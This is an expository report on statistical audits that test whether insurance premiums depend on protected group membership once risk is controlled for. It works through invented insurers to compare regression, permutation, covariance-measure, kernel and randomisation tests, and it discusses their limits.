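# Testing whether prices depend on group membership once risk is controlled for: conditional independence audits for proxy discrimination

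## What does it mean for a price to be independent of group membership once risk is known?

A conditional independence audit is a statistical test of whether customers of equal risk face the same prices, whatever their race, sex or other characteristic protected by anti-discrimination law. The auditor collects the premiums, interest rates or scores that a company has produced, and compares them across groups after controlling for some measure of how much each customer is likely to cost. The concern is proxy discrimination, in which prices depend on group membership indirectly, through variables that stand in for it. Most of the worked examples come from car insurance, but the method also applies to credit and mortgages.

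### How an insurer arrives at a premium

An insurer sells a policy before knowing what the policy will cost, so it bases the price on an estimate. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *How are your auto and homeowners insurance costs calculated?*, companies use a customer's risk factors to set prices that match the cost of future claims. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding your Auto Insurance Rates* lists the common factors for car insurance: age, gender, marital status, annual mileage, driving record, credit history, the type of vehicle and where the owner keeps it. Each insurer weighs these factors differently, so quotes for the same driver can differ widely. In this report, X denotes the permitted rating variables, those the insurer may lawfully use.

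The usual route from X to a dollar figure is a generalized linear model, a kind of regression that actuaries fit to past claims. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, explain the version most relevant here. The actuary often predicts the pure premium, which is dollars of loss per exposure (one car insured for one year, say). The model sets the logarithm of the expected loss equal to a weighted sum of the rating variables:

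ln(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Taking exponentials on both sides turns the sum into a product, so the rating plan becomes a base amount multiplied by a list of factors. This is the most common rating structure in insurance. With invented numbers, a base of $400 and factors of 1.5 for a young driver, 0.9 for low mileage and 1.2 for the neighbourhood give $648. The insurer then adds its expenses and profit to get the price, P.

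P can differ from what the insurer expects this driver to cost. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, describe a tariff as the result of sorting customers into classes, pooling their individual risk prices within each class, and sometimes shifting money between classes. Even if the tariff uses no group variable, pooling alone can push one group's average premium above its average risk and another's below.

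### Why leaving the group out does not remove it

The simplest rule against discrimination bars the protected attribute from the pricing formula. Many insurers go further and don't collect the attribute at all. US insurers generally do not ask for race, religion or national origin, as Chibanda notes in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (2022). Many European insurers have stopped asking for gender since an EU directive barred them from pricing on it, as Boonen, Fan and Quan report in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025).

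Computer scientists call this rule fairness through unawareness. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, call it functional blindness. They consider it weak because a company can satisfy it and still charge by group, for example by using drivers' ZIP codes, which are a good guide to race in a segregated city.

The mechanism does not require bad intent. Suppose some drivers look identical in the insurer's records except for their ZIP code, but for reasons missing from those records, drivers in group 1 cost $500 a year on average and drivers in group 0 cost $400. In a ZIP code where 90% of drivers belong to group 1, the average cost is $490. Where 10% do, it is $410. A model fitted without any data on group membership will still estimate an $80 difference between the two ZIP codes, due entirely to their different group shares.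 A group 0 driver in the first ZIP code pays the extra $80 too. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues show in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) that a cost estimate based on X alone is an average of the group-specific costs, weighted by how likely a person with that X is to belong to each group. Richer data can make these implicit predictions of group membership more accurate.

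A variable can correlate with group membership without being a stand-in for it. Chibanda retells an example that the American Academy of Actuaries gave in 2002: some minority groups are younger than the population at large, and young drivers pay more, so those groups pay more on average. Age would very likely still predict claims after an analyst controlled for minority status. A raw difference between groups' average prices therefore includes differences in risk, which insurance law has long let companies charge for, as well as the price differences between people of the same risk that the audit tests for.

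### The definitions

Let A be the group indicator (0 or 1 for two groups), and let R be the risk measure that the auditor accepts as a legitimate reason for prices to differ.

A price is *independent* of group membership if P has the same distribution in both groups, meaning that for every amount p, the share of drivers paying p or less is the same in group 0 as in group 1. This fairness criterion is usually called demographic parity. It ignores risk, which is the aim in some markets. Boonen and colleagues cite Irish private health insurance, where everyone on a plan pays the same regardless of health. Demographic parity is harder to defend in car insurance. Lindholm and colleagues imagine two insurers that could both use the same harmless predictor of claims. If the predictor happens to correlate with A among the first insurer's customers but not among the second's, only the second insurer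 may use it under demographic parity.

*Conditional independence* makes the comparison at equal risk. In symbols it is P ⟂ A | R, and it requires that

Pr(P ≤ p | R = r, A = 1) = Pr(P ≤ p | R = r, A = 0)

for every amount p and every risk level r at which both groups have members. Someone who already knows a driver's risk level then learns nothing about the driver's group from seeing the premium. As a fairness criterion this is conditional demographic parity, a definition that *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) credits to Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017).

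There is a looser version in wide use. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, state the strict criterion as equality of the whole price distribution and then, like most regulatory proposals, test only whether *average* prices are equal at equal risk:

E[P | R = r, A = 1] = E[P | R = r, A = 0]

Boonen and colleagues define the criterion by averages from the start, but two groups can pay the same on average and still be charged differently. Suppose every low-risk driver in group 0 pays $300, while half the low-risk drivers in group 1 pay $250 and the other half $350. The averages match, yet half of these group 1 drivers pay $50 more than any low-risk driver in group 0. Whether the averages match also depends on the scale. An auditor who works with the logarithm of the premium, as many do, would find group 1 paying about 1.4% less. The strict criterion doesn't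 depend on the scale because, as Ritov and colleagues point out, if a price satisfies it, so does anything computed from that price alone, including its logarithm or a yes-or-no flag for premiums above $400.

Ritov and colleagues' larger contribution was to treat conditional parity as one general criterion whose content depends on what the auditor conditions on. In their account, a claim of discrimination compares two groups that differ in the protected attribute but share something else. A woman who complains that her consulting firm pays her less than men in the same position implicitly accepts that the firm may pay by position. If the auditor conditions on nothing, the criterion is demographic parity. If the auditor conditions on the outcome that a prediction was meant to forecast, the criterion is equalized odds. The choice can change the verdict, as it did in a case they cite, graduate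 admissions at Berkeley in autumn 1973. Overall, the graduate division admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, the figures showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

The criterion is trivially met if we condition on everything the insurer used to set the price. If P is a fixed function of X, everyone with the same X pays the same price, so P ⟂ A | X must hold. Ritov and colleagues call the criterion vacuous when the conditioning variables include a proxy such as ZIP code, because conditioning on a variable permits the company to discriminate by it.

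### Three insurers and 200 drivers

An invented market with three insurers, two risk bands and two groups of 100 drivers each illustrates the definitions. Group 0 has 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk drivers, and group 1 has 40 low-risk and 60 high-risk drivers. All three insurers charge group 0's low-risk drivers $300 and its high-risk drivers $450. They differ only in what they charge group 1.

| | Group 1, low risk | Group 1, high risk | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Group coefficient in a regression on band and group |
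|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | $300 | $450 | $330 | $390 | $0 |
| Insurer 2 | $330 | $480 | $330 | $420 | $30 |
| Insurer 3 | $327 | $402 | $330 | $372 | $0 |

Insurer 1 sets prices by risk band alone. Group 1 pays $60 more on average, so independence fails, but the whole difference arises because group 1 has more high-risk drivers. Within each band, both groups pay the same, so conditional independence holds. The insurer could not easily satisfy both criteria. Cutting every group 1 premium by $60 would equalize the group averages at $330, but group 0 drivers would then pay $60 more than group 1 drivers of the same risk.

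Insurer 2 adds a $30 surcharge for group 1 in both bands. The raw gap grows to $90, with $60 due to risk and $30 due to the surcharge. Insurer 2 can do this without knowing anyone's group. If group 1 lives in one ZIP code and group 0 in another, a $30 surcharge on the first ZIP code has the same effect.

Insurer 3 adds $27 for group 1 in the low band and subtracts $48 in the high band. Anyone who knows a driver's band and premium can identify the driver's group, so conditional independence fails. The groups' average premiums also differ within each band. Yet a regression of price on band and group, the standard audit tool, gives a group coefficient of exactly zero. Such a regression assumes the gap is the same at every risk level, as Huang and Hooker acknowledge of their own. When the gap varies, the coefficient is a weighted average of the gaps in each band. Each band's weight is n₀n₁/(n₀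 + n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of drivers from each group in that band. The low band's weight is 80 × 40 / 120, or 26.67, and the high band's is 20 × 60 / 80, or 15. The weighted gaps are therefore +$720 in the low band and −$720 in the high band, which cancel.

These premiums were chosen so that the gaps cancel exactly, which will rarely happen with real premiums. In practice, the danger is partial cancellation, which can make a real disparity look small enough to tolerate. An auditor can guard against it by estimating a separate gap for each band, which in this market recovers both the $27 and the −$48.

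Insurer 3 also has no single "average gap at equal risk", because the average depends on how the two gaps are weighted. Group 1 pays $18 less than group 0 if the weights are group 1's mix of bands, but $12 more if they are group 0's. Hansen and colleagues point out that, for tariffs in general, measured effects on a protected group can change with the reference population, and that the insurer's current customers may differ from the people to whom the tariff will apply.

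### What an auditor has to choose

All this took P, A and R as given. In a real audit somebody has to pick them.

Huang and Hooker list the common choices for the price to audit: the quoted premium, the pure premium, the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) or simply whether the company approved the applicant. An audit of pure premiums examines the insurer's cost model but misses whatever the insurer adds afterwards. Quotes are closer to the prices customers face, but they may describe only one sort of customer. Ritov and colleagues used quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a Toyota Camry, and only the address varied.

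Insurers rarely record the group indicator, A, so auditors may have to infer each person's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that lending regulators typically did this in retrospective investigations, while Colorado, under a 2021 law, is moving towards having insurers test themselves on an ongoing basis. Auditors can also use areas instead of people, with A as the minority share of a ZIP code's population. They often split that share at a threshold such as 50%, but Ritov and colleagues warn that this hides price differences among areas on the same side of the threshold.

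The meaning of the result depends most on the risk measure. It might be the average claims cost per insured car in an area, a list of variables that a regulator has approved, or the driver's own claims, which are partly luck. Ritov and colleagues used area averages but said they would have preferred claims from drivers who matched the teacher in their study. For Boonen and colleagues, a variable belongs in the conditioning set only if it captures real differences in expected loss, does so consistently across groups, and does not itself act as a proxy. Statistics alone cannot settle which variables qualify, because that is partly a legal and ethical question. Insurer 1 fails its audit by $60 if the audit uses no risk measure, and Insurer 2's ZIP code surcharge passes if the risk measure includes ZIP code.

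## How is conditional independence tested on prices?

In real data, two groups will almost never pay exactly the same at equal risk, so an auditor has to distinguish a real difference from one caused by which drivers happened to be in the sample. In all the tests below, the auditor reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and then works out how large it would tend to be if P and A were independent given R. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one under conditional independence. If it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%, the auditor rejects conditional independence.

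The test will miss any kind of price difference for which the statistic stays near zero, no matter how many drivers the auditor adds. It will also flag prices that meet the criterion (a Type I error) if the auditor misjudges how the statistic behaves under independence.

The three invented insurers make good test cases. Insurer 1 charges by risk band alone, Insurer 2 adds $30 for group 1 in both bands, and Insurer 3 adds $27 for group 1 in the low band and subtracts $48 in the high band. Suppose their 200 drivers are a random sample from a larger customer base.

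### Shuffling prices within risk bands

The simplest test needs no model of prices at all. The auditor sorts drivers into bands of similar risk and computes a statistic. Next, the auditor shuffles the premiums at random among the drivers within each band, never moving a premium from one band to another, and computes the statistic again. If price and group are independent at equal risk, and everyone in a band really has the same risk, the shuffled market is just as likely as the real one. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of them in which the statistic was at least as large as in the real data. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, write this as

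p = (1/|Π|) Σ 1{T(P_σ, A, R) ≥ T(P, A, R)}

where the sum runs over the set Π of all rearrangements σ that keep every premium in its band, |Π| is the number of them, and 1{…} equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

The auditor can choose the statistic T. One of Chen and colleagues' examples takes each band's absolute covariance between group membership and price, then averages over the bands. For two groups, the covariance in a band is s(1 − s) times the price gap, where s is group 1's share of the drivers in that band. Insurer 3's covariances are ⅓ × ⅔ × $27 = 6 in the low band and ¾ × ¼ × (−$48) = −9 in the high band, so the statistic is (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. Shuffling typically leaves a price gap of two or three dollars in the low band and about five in the high band. A shuffle would reach 7.5 only if it reproduced the original split exactly, which has a probability of less than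 one in 10⁵⁰, so the test rejects conditional independence.

Dropping the signs is essential here because an auditor who kept them and weighted the bands by size would get 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 0 and pass Insurer 3. Insurer 1 passes either way, since everyone in a band pays the same and shuffling changes nothing.

With only a few distinct values of R, the bands choose themselves. The auditor can run an ordinary independence test at each value and combine the results, as Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, point out. Average claims cost is a continuous quantity, though, and hardly any two ZIP codes share the same figure. The auditor has to group similar values together and assume that prices and group shares change smoothly with risk. (Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as Shah and Peters proved.)

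If the bands are too wide, risk still varies inside them, and the test picks up legitimate price differences. Merging Insurer 1's two bands, for example, would expose its $60 raw gap and produce a false alarm. If the bands are too narrow, each holds few drivers, perhaps all from one group, and the test loses power. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, find that larger samples need narrower bands, because more data makes even small leftover differences in risk detectable. In their theory, the number of bands grows roughly as n^(2/5), where n is the sample size, which gives about 40 bands for 10,000 drivers. They also propose using two sets of bands, shuffling within narrow ones to limit false alarms and computing the statistic over wide ones to preserve power.

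Chen and colleagues instead use bands of just two drivers. The auditor sorts drivers by risk, pairs neighbours, and counts how often the driver with the higher premium in a pair belongs to group 1. They show that when prices and group shares vary smoothly with risk, using pairs reduces the test's power by at most a constant factor. Their count keeps the sign of each difference, so if the auditor always bets that group 1 pays more, the differences in Insurer 3's two bands partly cancel.

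### Regressing price on risk and group

The standard audit, according to Huang and Hooker, is a regression of the price on the group indicator and the legitimate risk factors:

P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂A + error

The auditor divides the estimate of β₂ by its standard error and rejects independence at the 5% level if the ratio is outside about ±1.96. The method is popular because it takes seconds to run, can include several risk variables at once, and gives β₂ in dollars, so a regulator can compare it with a tolerance.

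The regression's main weakness is that it gives Insurer 3 a coefficient of exactly zero, even though its prices differ by group in both risk bands. The usual fix is to add the product of risk and group as a variable, so that the gap can change with risk. If R is 1 for high-risk drivers and 0 for low-risk ones, Insurer 3's coefficient on A becomes 27 and the coefficient on the product becomes −75, which add up to the correct gap of −$48 in the high band. Ritov and colleagues included such a product when they regressed one insurer's premiums on risk and the white share of each ZIP code. But the auditor has to think of adding the product, and because it only lets the gap change in a straight line with risk, it will still miss a gap that rises and then falls.

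The regression can also find a group difference where none exists, because it assumes that price rises with risk in a straight line. For example, an insurer might charge $300, $330 and $420 to drivers with expected claims of $200, $300 and $400, regardless of group. Of 100 drivers in group 0, 45 are at the lowest risk level, 10 in the middle and 45 at the highest. In group 1 the numbers are 10, 80 and 10. Group 0 pays $357 on average and group 1 pays $336. Because both groups have the same average risk, the straight line can't account for any of this difference, and the regression estimates that group 1 pays $21 less at equal risk, even though drivers at the same risk level all pay the same price. Replacing the straight line with a separate intercept for each risk level fixes the problem.

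The textbook formula for the standard error assumes random errors, but an insurer's pricing algorithm returns the same quote every time, so Huang and Hooker use a different formula.

### The generalised covariance measure

The assumption of a straight-line relationship is the part of the regression that an auditor can most easily get wrong. Shah and Peters designed a test that does not require it, the generalised covariance measure, which lets the auditor predict with any method, from a simple average to a machine-learning model.

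The auditor builds one model that predicts P from R and another that predicts A from R. If A is a yes-or-no indicator, the second model estimates the probability that a driver with that risk belongs to group 1. Each driver then has two residuals, one showing how far the price lies above or below what risk predicts, and the other showing the same for group membership. The auditor multiplies the two residuals for each driver i to get a product mᵢ:

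mᵢ = (Pᵢ − predicted Pᵢ) × (Aᵢ − predicted Aᵢ)

The test statistic is the average of these products divided by its standard error:

T = √n × (mean of mᵢ) / (standard deviation of mᵢ)

If group 1 drivers tend to pay more than their risk predicts, the products are mostly positive. Under conditional independence, the products average to zero, and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, provided both models are accurate enough. The auditor rejects conditional independence at the 5% level if T lies outside ±1.96.

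Using two models makes the test less sensitive to errors in either one. Suppose the price model is $10 too low for some drivers. Multiplying the price residual by A itself would add $5 to the average product for those drivers if half of them belong to group 1. Multiplying it by a group residual that is off by 0.05 adds only $0.50. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, and Shah and Peters require only that the product of their mean squared errors shrink faster than 1/n, so each model's error can shrink fairly slowly.

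With two risk bands, the best prediction is the band average. For Insurer 3, the average price is $309 in the low band and $414 in the high band, and group 1 makes up ⅓ of the low band and ¾ of the high band.

| Insurer 3 | Drivers | Price residual | Group residual | Product | Product × drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, group 0 | 80 | −$9 | −⅓ | 3 | 240 |
| Low risk, group 1 | 40 | +$18 | +⅔ | 12 | 480 |
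| High risk, group 0 | 20 | +$36 | −¾ | −27 | −540 |
| High risk, group 1 | 60 | −$12 | +¼ | −3 | −180 |

The low band contributes +720 and the high band −720, so T is zero. For Insurer 2, the same arithmetic gives a mean product of 6.25 with a standard error of 0.39, so T is about 16. For Insurer 1, risk predicts the price perfectly, so every price residual is zero. That leaves no price variation to test, and T is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

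Shah and Peters are explicit about this limit. What T estimates, before scaling, is the covariance between price and group at each level of risk, averaged over all levels. For two groups, that average is

E[π(R)(1 − π(R)) × Δ(R)]

where π(R) is group 1's share at risk R and Δ(R) is the gap in average price. These are the same weights that the regression coefficient uses when it has an intercept for each band, so the two methods give zero for the same insurers. Two kinds of dependence drop out of the formula. One is a gap that changes sign with risk, as Insurer 3's does. The other is a difference in how widely prices spread when the averages match, because Δ(R) is then zero everywhere.

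In *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021) handle changes of sign by multiplying each product by a weight that depends on risk. With a weight of +1 in the low band and −1 in the high band, Insurer 3's contributions add up instead of cancelling, which raises the mean product to 7.2 and T to about 13.6.

An auditor who picks the weights after looking at the gaps will find dependence too easily. Scheidegger and colleagues therefore suggest either fixing several weight functions in advance and combining the results, or estimating the sign of the gap on one part of the sample and running the test on the rest. They compared both versions with the original test in a simulation with 200 observations, varying the effect of one variable on the other from a straight line to a parabola. With the parabola, the original test rejected independence only about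 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, while both weighted versions kept considerable power. With the straight line, the original test did better. Estimating the weights leaves less data for the test, which isn't worthwhile when the gap has the same sign everywhere.

For two groups, well-chosen weights can reveal a gap in average prices at any risk level. If the groups' prices differ only in spread, no weights will reveal it, because the gap in averages is zero at every risk level and so is any weighted sum of those gaps.

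### Kernel tests

To detect a difference in spread, the auditor has to test a transformation of the price rather than the price itself. In the earlier example, low-risk drivers pay $300 in group 0 and either $250 or $350 in group 1, and the average prices match. But the distance from $300 is $0 in group 0 and $50 in group 1, so an auditor who ran the covariance measure on that distance would find the difference. Because nobody knows beforehand which transformation will reveal a problem, kernel tests try a huge family of them at the same time.

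He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give a theorem that explains why this works. P and A are conditionally independent given R exactly when

E[w(R) × (f(P) − E[f(P) | R]) × (g(A) − E[g(A) | R])] = 0

for all functions f, g and w whose squares have finite averages. The generalised covariance measure checks a single case, with f(P) = P, g(A) = A and w(R) = 1. Scheidegger and colleagues vary w. A kernel test varies all three.

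The ordinary residuals of P and A can be dependent even when P and A are conditionally independent given R, so testing those residuals for any kind of dependence can give a false positive. Shah and Peters give an example with two variables that each equal R multiplied by independent noise. The variables are conditionally independent given R, but both residuals tend to be large when R is far from zero, which makes the residuals dependent. Something similar can happen with premiums if prices vary more among high-risk drivers and the groups are also more evenly mixed among those drivers. The kernel test avoids this problem by transforming the price and group first, then subtracting what risk predicts.

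A kernel scores how similar two values are. The most common choice, the Gaussian kernel, scores two prices p and p′ as exp(−(p − p′)²/2ℓ²), where the auditor chooses the length ℓ. With ℓ = $50, two identical prices score 1, prices $50 apart score 0.61, and prices $150 apart score 0.01. Computing a score is mathematically equivalent to comparing two long lists of transformed prices, one for each price, so the auditor never has to write the transformations down.

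The statistic is an average over pairs of drivers. For each pair, the auditor measures how similar the two drivers are in risk, in price residual, and in group residual, then multiplies the three numbers. The residuals are those of the transformed variables. The average is large if drivers with similar risk and similar price residuals also tend to have similar group residuals.

The simplest kernels are enough to detect the dependence at Insurer 3. The similarity of two price residuals is their product, and likewise for the group residuals. If two drivers have a risk similarity of 1 when they share a band and 0 otherwise, the product of the three similarities averages 25.9 over all pairs. If every pair has a risk similarity of 1, the average is zero, because the bands' contributions cancel again. He et al. show that the covariance measure is almost a special case of the kernel test, and that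 the kernel test needs a well-chosen kernel for the conditioning variable to have good power. Their method of choosing this kernel makes the test more powerful, but it can also produce more false alarms.

In the notation of the research papers, φ(P), ψ(R) and χ(A) are the lists of transformed values, and the test uses the operator

C = E[(φ(P) − E[φ(P) | R]) ⊗ ψ(R) ⊗ (χ(A) − E[χ(A) | R])]

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The test statistic is the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of C, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. If the kernels are rich enough, as Gaussian kernels are, this norm is zero only when P ⟂ A | R. Ritov and colleagues applied a test from this family to insurers' quotes.

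The p-value is harder to compute than for the covariance measure, because under independence the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables whose weights depend on the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a 2026 survey, lists two usual approximations, a fitted gamma distribution and simulation. In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) found that the gamma approximation gave incorrect p-values in their preliminary experiments. They instead used the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly multiplies each observation's contribution by +1 or −1 at random to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

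In one of their simulations, part of the noise in the first variable was the square of the noise in the second, so the residuals were dependent but uncorrelated. The covariance measure almost never rejected independence, while the kernel tests had high power.

The test has several drawbacks. Computing time typically grows with the cube of the sample size, according to the survey, so testing ten times as many drivers takes about a thousand times as long, although faster approximations exist. The result can depend on the kernel and its length ℓ. Errors in predicting the transformed variables can also look like dependence, and He and colleagues note that the test has a reputation for false alarms. A rejection also doesn't show which group pays more, or by how many dollars.

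### Comparing two predictors

If conditional independence holds, adding A to a model that already uses R should not improve its predictions of P, and an auditor can check this directly.

Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023), in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, analyse a version that Dai and colleagues developed. The auditor splits the data in two. On one part, the auditor trains a model that predicts price from risk alone and another that predicts it from risk and group. On the other part, the auditor records each driver's prediction error under both models, often as a squared error, and takes the difference:

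Dᵢ = error without A − error with A

The statistic is √n times the mean of Dᵢ, divided by the standard deviation of Dᵢ. Only an improvement counts as evidence, so a 5% test rejects when the statistic exceeds 1.645. The procedure also adds a little random noise to each Dᵢ, because the statistic would otherwise be zero divided by zero when the two models make identical predictions, as they do for Insurer 1.

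The test catches Insurer 3 only if the model allows the effect of group to differ between bands. The best prediction from risk alone is the band average, with a mean squared error of 270, or a typical error of about $16. A decision tree that splits by band and then by group predicts every premium exactly. A model that can only add a fixed amount for group 1 would estimate that amount as $0, as in the regression, and would not reduce the error.

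A poor model of risk can make prices appear to depend on group membership when they don't. In the example with premiums of $300, $330 and $420, a straight line predicts the prices badly. Adding the group indicator reduces the error, even though group isn't used to set prices, only because the indicator carries information about risk that the line misses. Maia Polo and colleagues developed a more robust variant of the test for this reason.

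Even with perfect models, a comparison of squared errors detects only gaps in average price, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average. An auditor can get round this by turning the prediction around and checking whether the price helps to predict the group. If A is a yes-or-no indicator, conditional independence holds exactly when

Pr(A = 1 | R, P) = Pr(A = 1 | R)

so any dependence at all, including a difference in spread, gives a good enough classifier something to work with. In the $250-or-$350 example, the premium alone identifies every low-risk driver's group.

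### Redrawing group membership

The remaining method, conditional randomisation, resembles shuffling but does not need risk bands. The auditor estimates the probability that a driver with risk R belongs to group 1, then uses that probability to randomly assign every driver a new group, leaving prices and risks unchanged. The new groups therefore have the same relationship to risk as the real ones but no further connection with price.

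The auditor computes a statistic on the real data and on B redrawn versions. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

Kim and colleagues trace this framework to Candès and colleagues (2018). If the auditor knows the distribution of A given R, the test is valid at any sample size and with any test statistic. A related version, the conditional permutation test, rearranges the existing group labels instead of drawing new ones.

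Because the redrawing accounts for risk, the auditor can use a statistic as simple as the raw difference in average price. Insurer 1's raw gap is $60. If the auditor redraws membership with probabilities of ⅓ in the low band and ¾ in the high band, the redrawn groups also differ by about $60, give or take $9, so Insurer 1 passes. Insurer 2's raw gap is $90, against about $65 after redrawing, with a standard deviation of about $10. That is enough to reject conditional independence, but it is much weaker evidence than the covariance measure's T of 16, because chance variation in the groups' risk mix affects the raw gap and obscures the surcharge. Insurer 3's raw gap is $42, and the redrawn gaps also average about $42, so this test misses Insurer 3. To detect it, the auditor needs a statistic that treats the bands separately, such as the average absolute covariance used for shuffling.

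The probabilities of group membership given risk have to be right. If an auditor ignored risk and redrew everyone's group with a fair coin, the average price gap between the imaginary groups would be near zero, and the auditor would wrongly flag Insurer 1. Maia Polo and colleagues used logistic regression on car insurance data to estimate, from a ZIP code's risk, the probability that it was a minority area.

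Estimating the probabilities requires no prices, so an auditor who has risk figures and census data for every ZIP code in a state can use them all, even with quotes for only some. When there are several risk variables, modeling who lives where is also often easier than sorting areas into bands that match on every variable.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within risk bands | Narrow bands containing both groups | Whatever the chosen statistic misses; signed averages cancel across bands |
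| Regression on risk and group | The correct shape of the link between risk and price | Gaps that change sign with risk, unless the model allows for them; differences in spread |
| Generalised covariance measure | Good models of price given risk and of group given risk | Gaps that cancel across risk levels; differences in spread |
| Weighted covariance measure | The same, plus weights fixed in advance or data set aside to estimate them | Differences in spread |
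| Kernel test | Good predictions of the transformed variables, suitable kernels and ample computing time | In principle nothing, with rich enough kernels; in practice, patterns that the chosen kernels blur |
| Predictor comparison | Separate training and test data, and flexible models | Patterns that the models cannot represent; differences in spread if it predicts price with squared error |
| Conditional randomisation | A good estimate of the distribution of A given R | Whatever the chosen statistic misses |

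## When can the result of such a test be trusted?

An auditor who tests at the 5% level expects to wrongly flag about one in twenty of the insurers whose prices meet the criterion. That rate holds only under assumptions about the data, and the auditor cannot check all of them.

### No test works for every possible market

Shah and Peters proved that an auditor with a continuous risk measure cannot do without such assumptions. For any sample size and any significance level α, they showed that

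if Pr(reject) ≤ α for every distribution in which P ⟂ A | R holds,
then Pr(reject) ≤ α for every distribution in which it fails.

A 5% test that keeps its false-alarm rate in every possible market therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting an insurer that charges by group. The auditor would do at least as well by ignoring the data and flagging 5% of insurers at random. This result covers yes-or-no group indicators, and it holds even if every variable has a bounded range. Testing whether price and group are independent without controlling for risk is much easier, because shuffling premiums among all drivers gives the right false-alarm rate for any distribution.

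The proof relies on the fact that the fine detail of R can contain information about the group that a test misses. Suppose an insurer charges group 1 drivers $30 more at every risk level, and the auditor's risk figures run to many decimal places. A second market has the same drivers and premiums, except that the twelfth decimal of each risk figure is odd for group 1 and even for group 0. In this market R reveals the group, so A adds no information and P ⟂ A | R holds. A test that ignores the twelfth decimal will flag both markets equally often, so if it may flag the second market at most 5% of the time, it will catch the $30 surcharge at most 5% of the time. A test that used the twelfth decimal would have the same problem with the thirteenth. Shah and Peters use binary digits, and show that for any given test the group can be encoded in a digit too far down for the test to detect.

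Real claims figures don't encode race in their twelfth decimal place, and He and colleagues doubt that this construction explains why the tests so often fail in practice. They attribute the failures to ordinary prediction error. The theorem still matters to an auditor because it means that every p-value from such a test depends on some assumption about how prices and group shares vary with risk.

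### Assumptions that make a valid test possible

The problem disappears if R takes only a few values. Sorting a continuous measure into bands does not solve it, because banding still assumes that prices and group shares change smoothly with risk. He and colleagues argue that shuffling within bands amounts to predicting each driver's price and group from the drivers closest in risk, so it relies on much the same assumption as the regression methods.

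The result of the generalised covariance measure can be trusted only if the predictions of price and group from risk improve fast enough as the sample grows. This requirement is mild with one risk variable, where a curve of limited steepness is enough, but it becomes stricter as the auditor adds more. Shah and Peters's smoothness condition requires at least one of the two relationships, price with risk or group with risk, to have a smoothness of d/2 or more, where d is the number of risk variables. With six variables, the relationship needs roughly three derivatives.

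Conditional randomisation is valid if the auditor knows the exact distribution of A given R, but in practice they have to estimate it. He and colleagues cite a bound by Berrett and co-workers, which shows that using an estimate raises the false-alarm probability by at most the distance between the true and estimated distributions. That distance is measured over the group memberships of the whole sample, so small errors for each driver can add up.

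### How a poor model of price produces false alarms

For example, the insurer charges $300, $330 and $420 at three risk levels, regardless of group. Most of group 1 is at the middle level, and most of group 0 is at the lowest or highest. Suppose the auditor runs the covariance measure and fits a straight line for each of its two models.

The line for price is $13.50 too low at both ends of the risk range and $16.50 too high in the middle. The line for group membership is flat at 50%, although group 1's true share is 18% at the ends and 89% in the middle. Drivers therefore seem to pay more than their risk predicts where group 1 is scarce. The products of the residuals average −5.25, and T is about −14. Drivers of equal risk all pay the same, but the auditor would conclude with great confidence that group 1 gets a discount.

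Maia Polo and colleagues give the general formula. In large samples, the average product approaches

E[Cov(P, A | R)] + E[δ_P(R) × δ_A(R)]

where δ_P and δ_A are the errors that remain in the models of price and group however much training data they get. Under conditional independence the covariance is zero, but the product of the errors may not be. Collecting more drivers makes the false alarm more likely, because T grows with √n. If the error term is a tenth of the standard deviation of the products, a 5% test gives a false alarm 17% of the time with 100 drivers, 52% with 400 and almost always with 10,000.

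Only one of the two models has to be right. If the auditor in the example uses the true group shares, T is zero no matter how badly the line fits the prices.

Flexible models make the test more reliable, but any model can fail if the relationship it has to fit is complex enough. Shah and Peters simulated two variables that both followed the curve exp(−r²/2) sin(ar), plus independent noise, so the variables were conditionally independent given r for every value of a. A larger a makes the curve oscillate faster. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, they could always find an a large enough that the covariance measure, using boosted decision trees, gave false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time.

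Kernel tests have the same weakness. He and colleagues ran one with three conditioning variables, using 200 observations to train the models and 200 to run the test. At a nominal 5% level, the test gave false alarms 21% of the time when both tested variables depended on the same conditioning variable, and 10% when they depended on different ones. Insurance may often resemble the worse case, since prices and group shares can both follow the same measure of claims costs. When the models are poorly trained, choosing the kernel on R for maximum power can increase false alarms, because it may favour a kernel that picks up the models' shared errors. However, choosing the kernel this way slightly reduced false alarms when both tested variables depended on the same conditioning variable.

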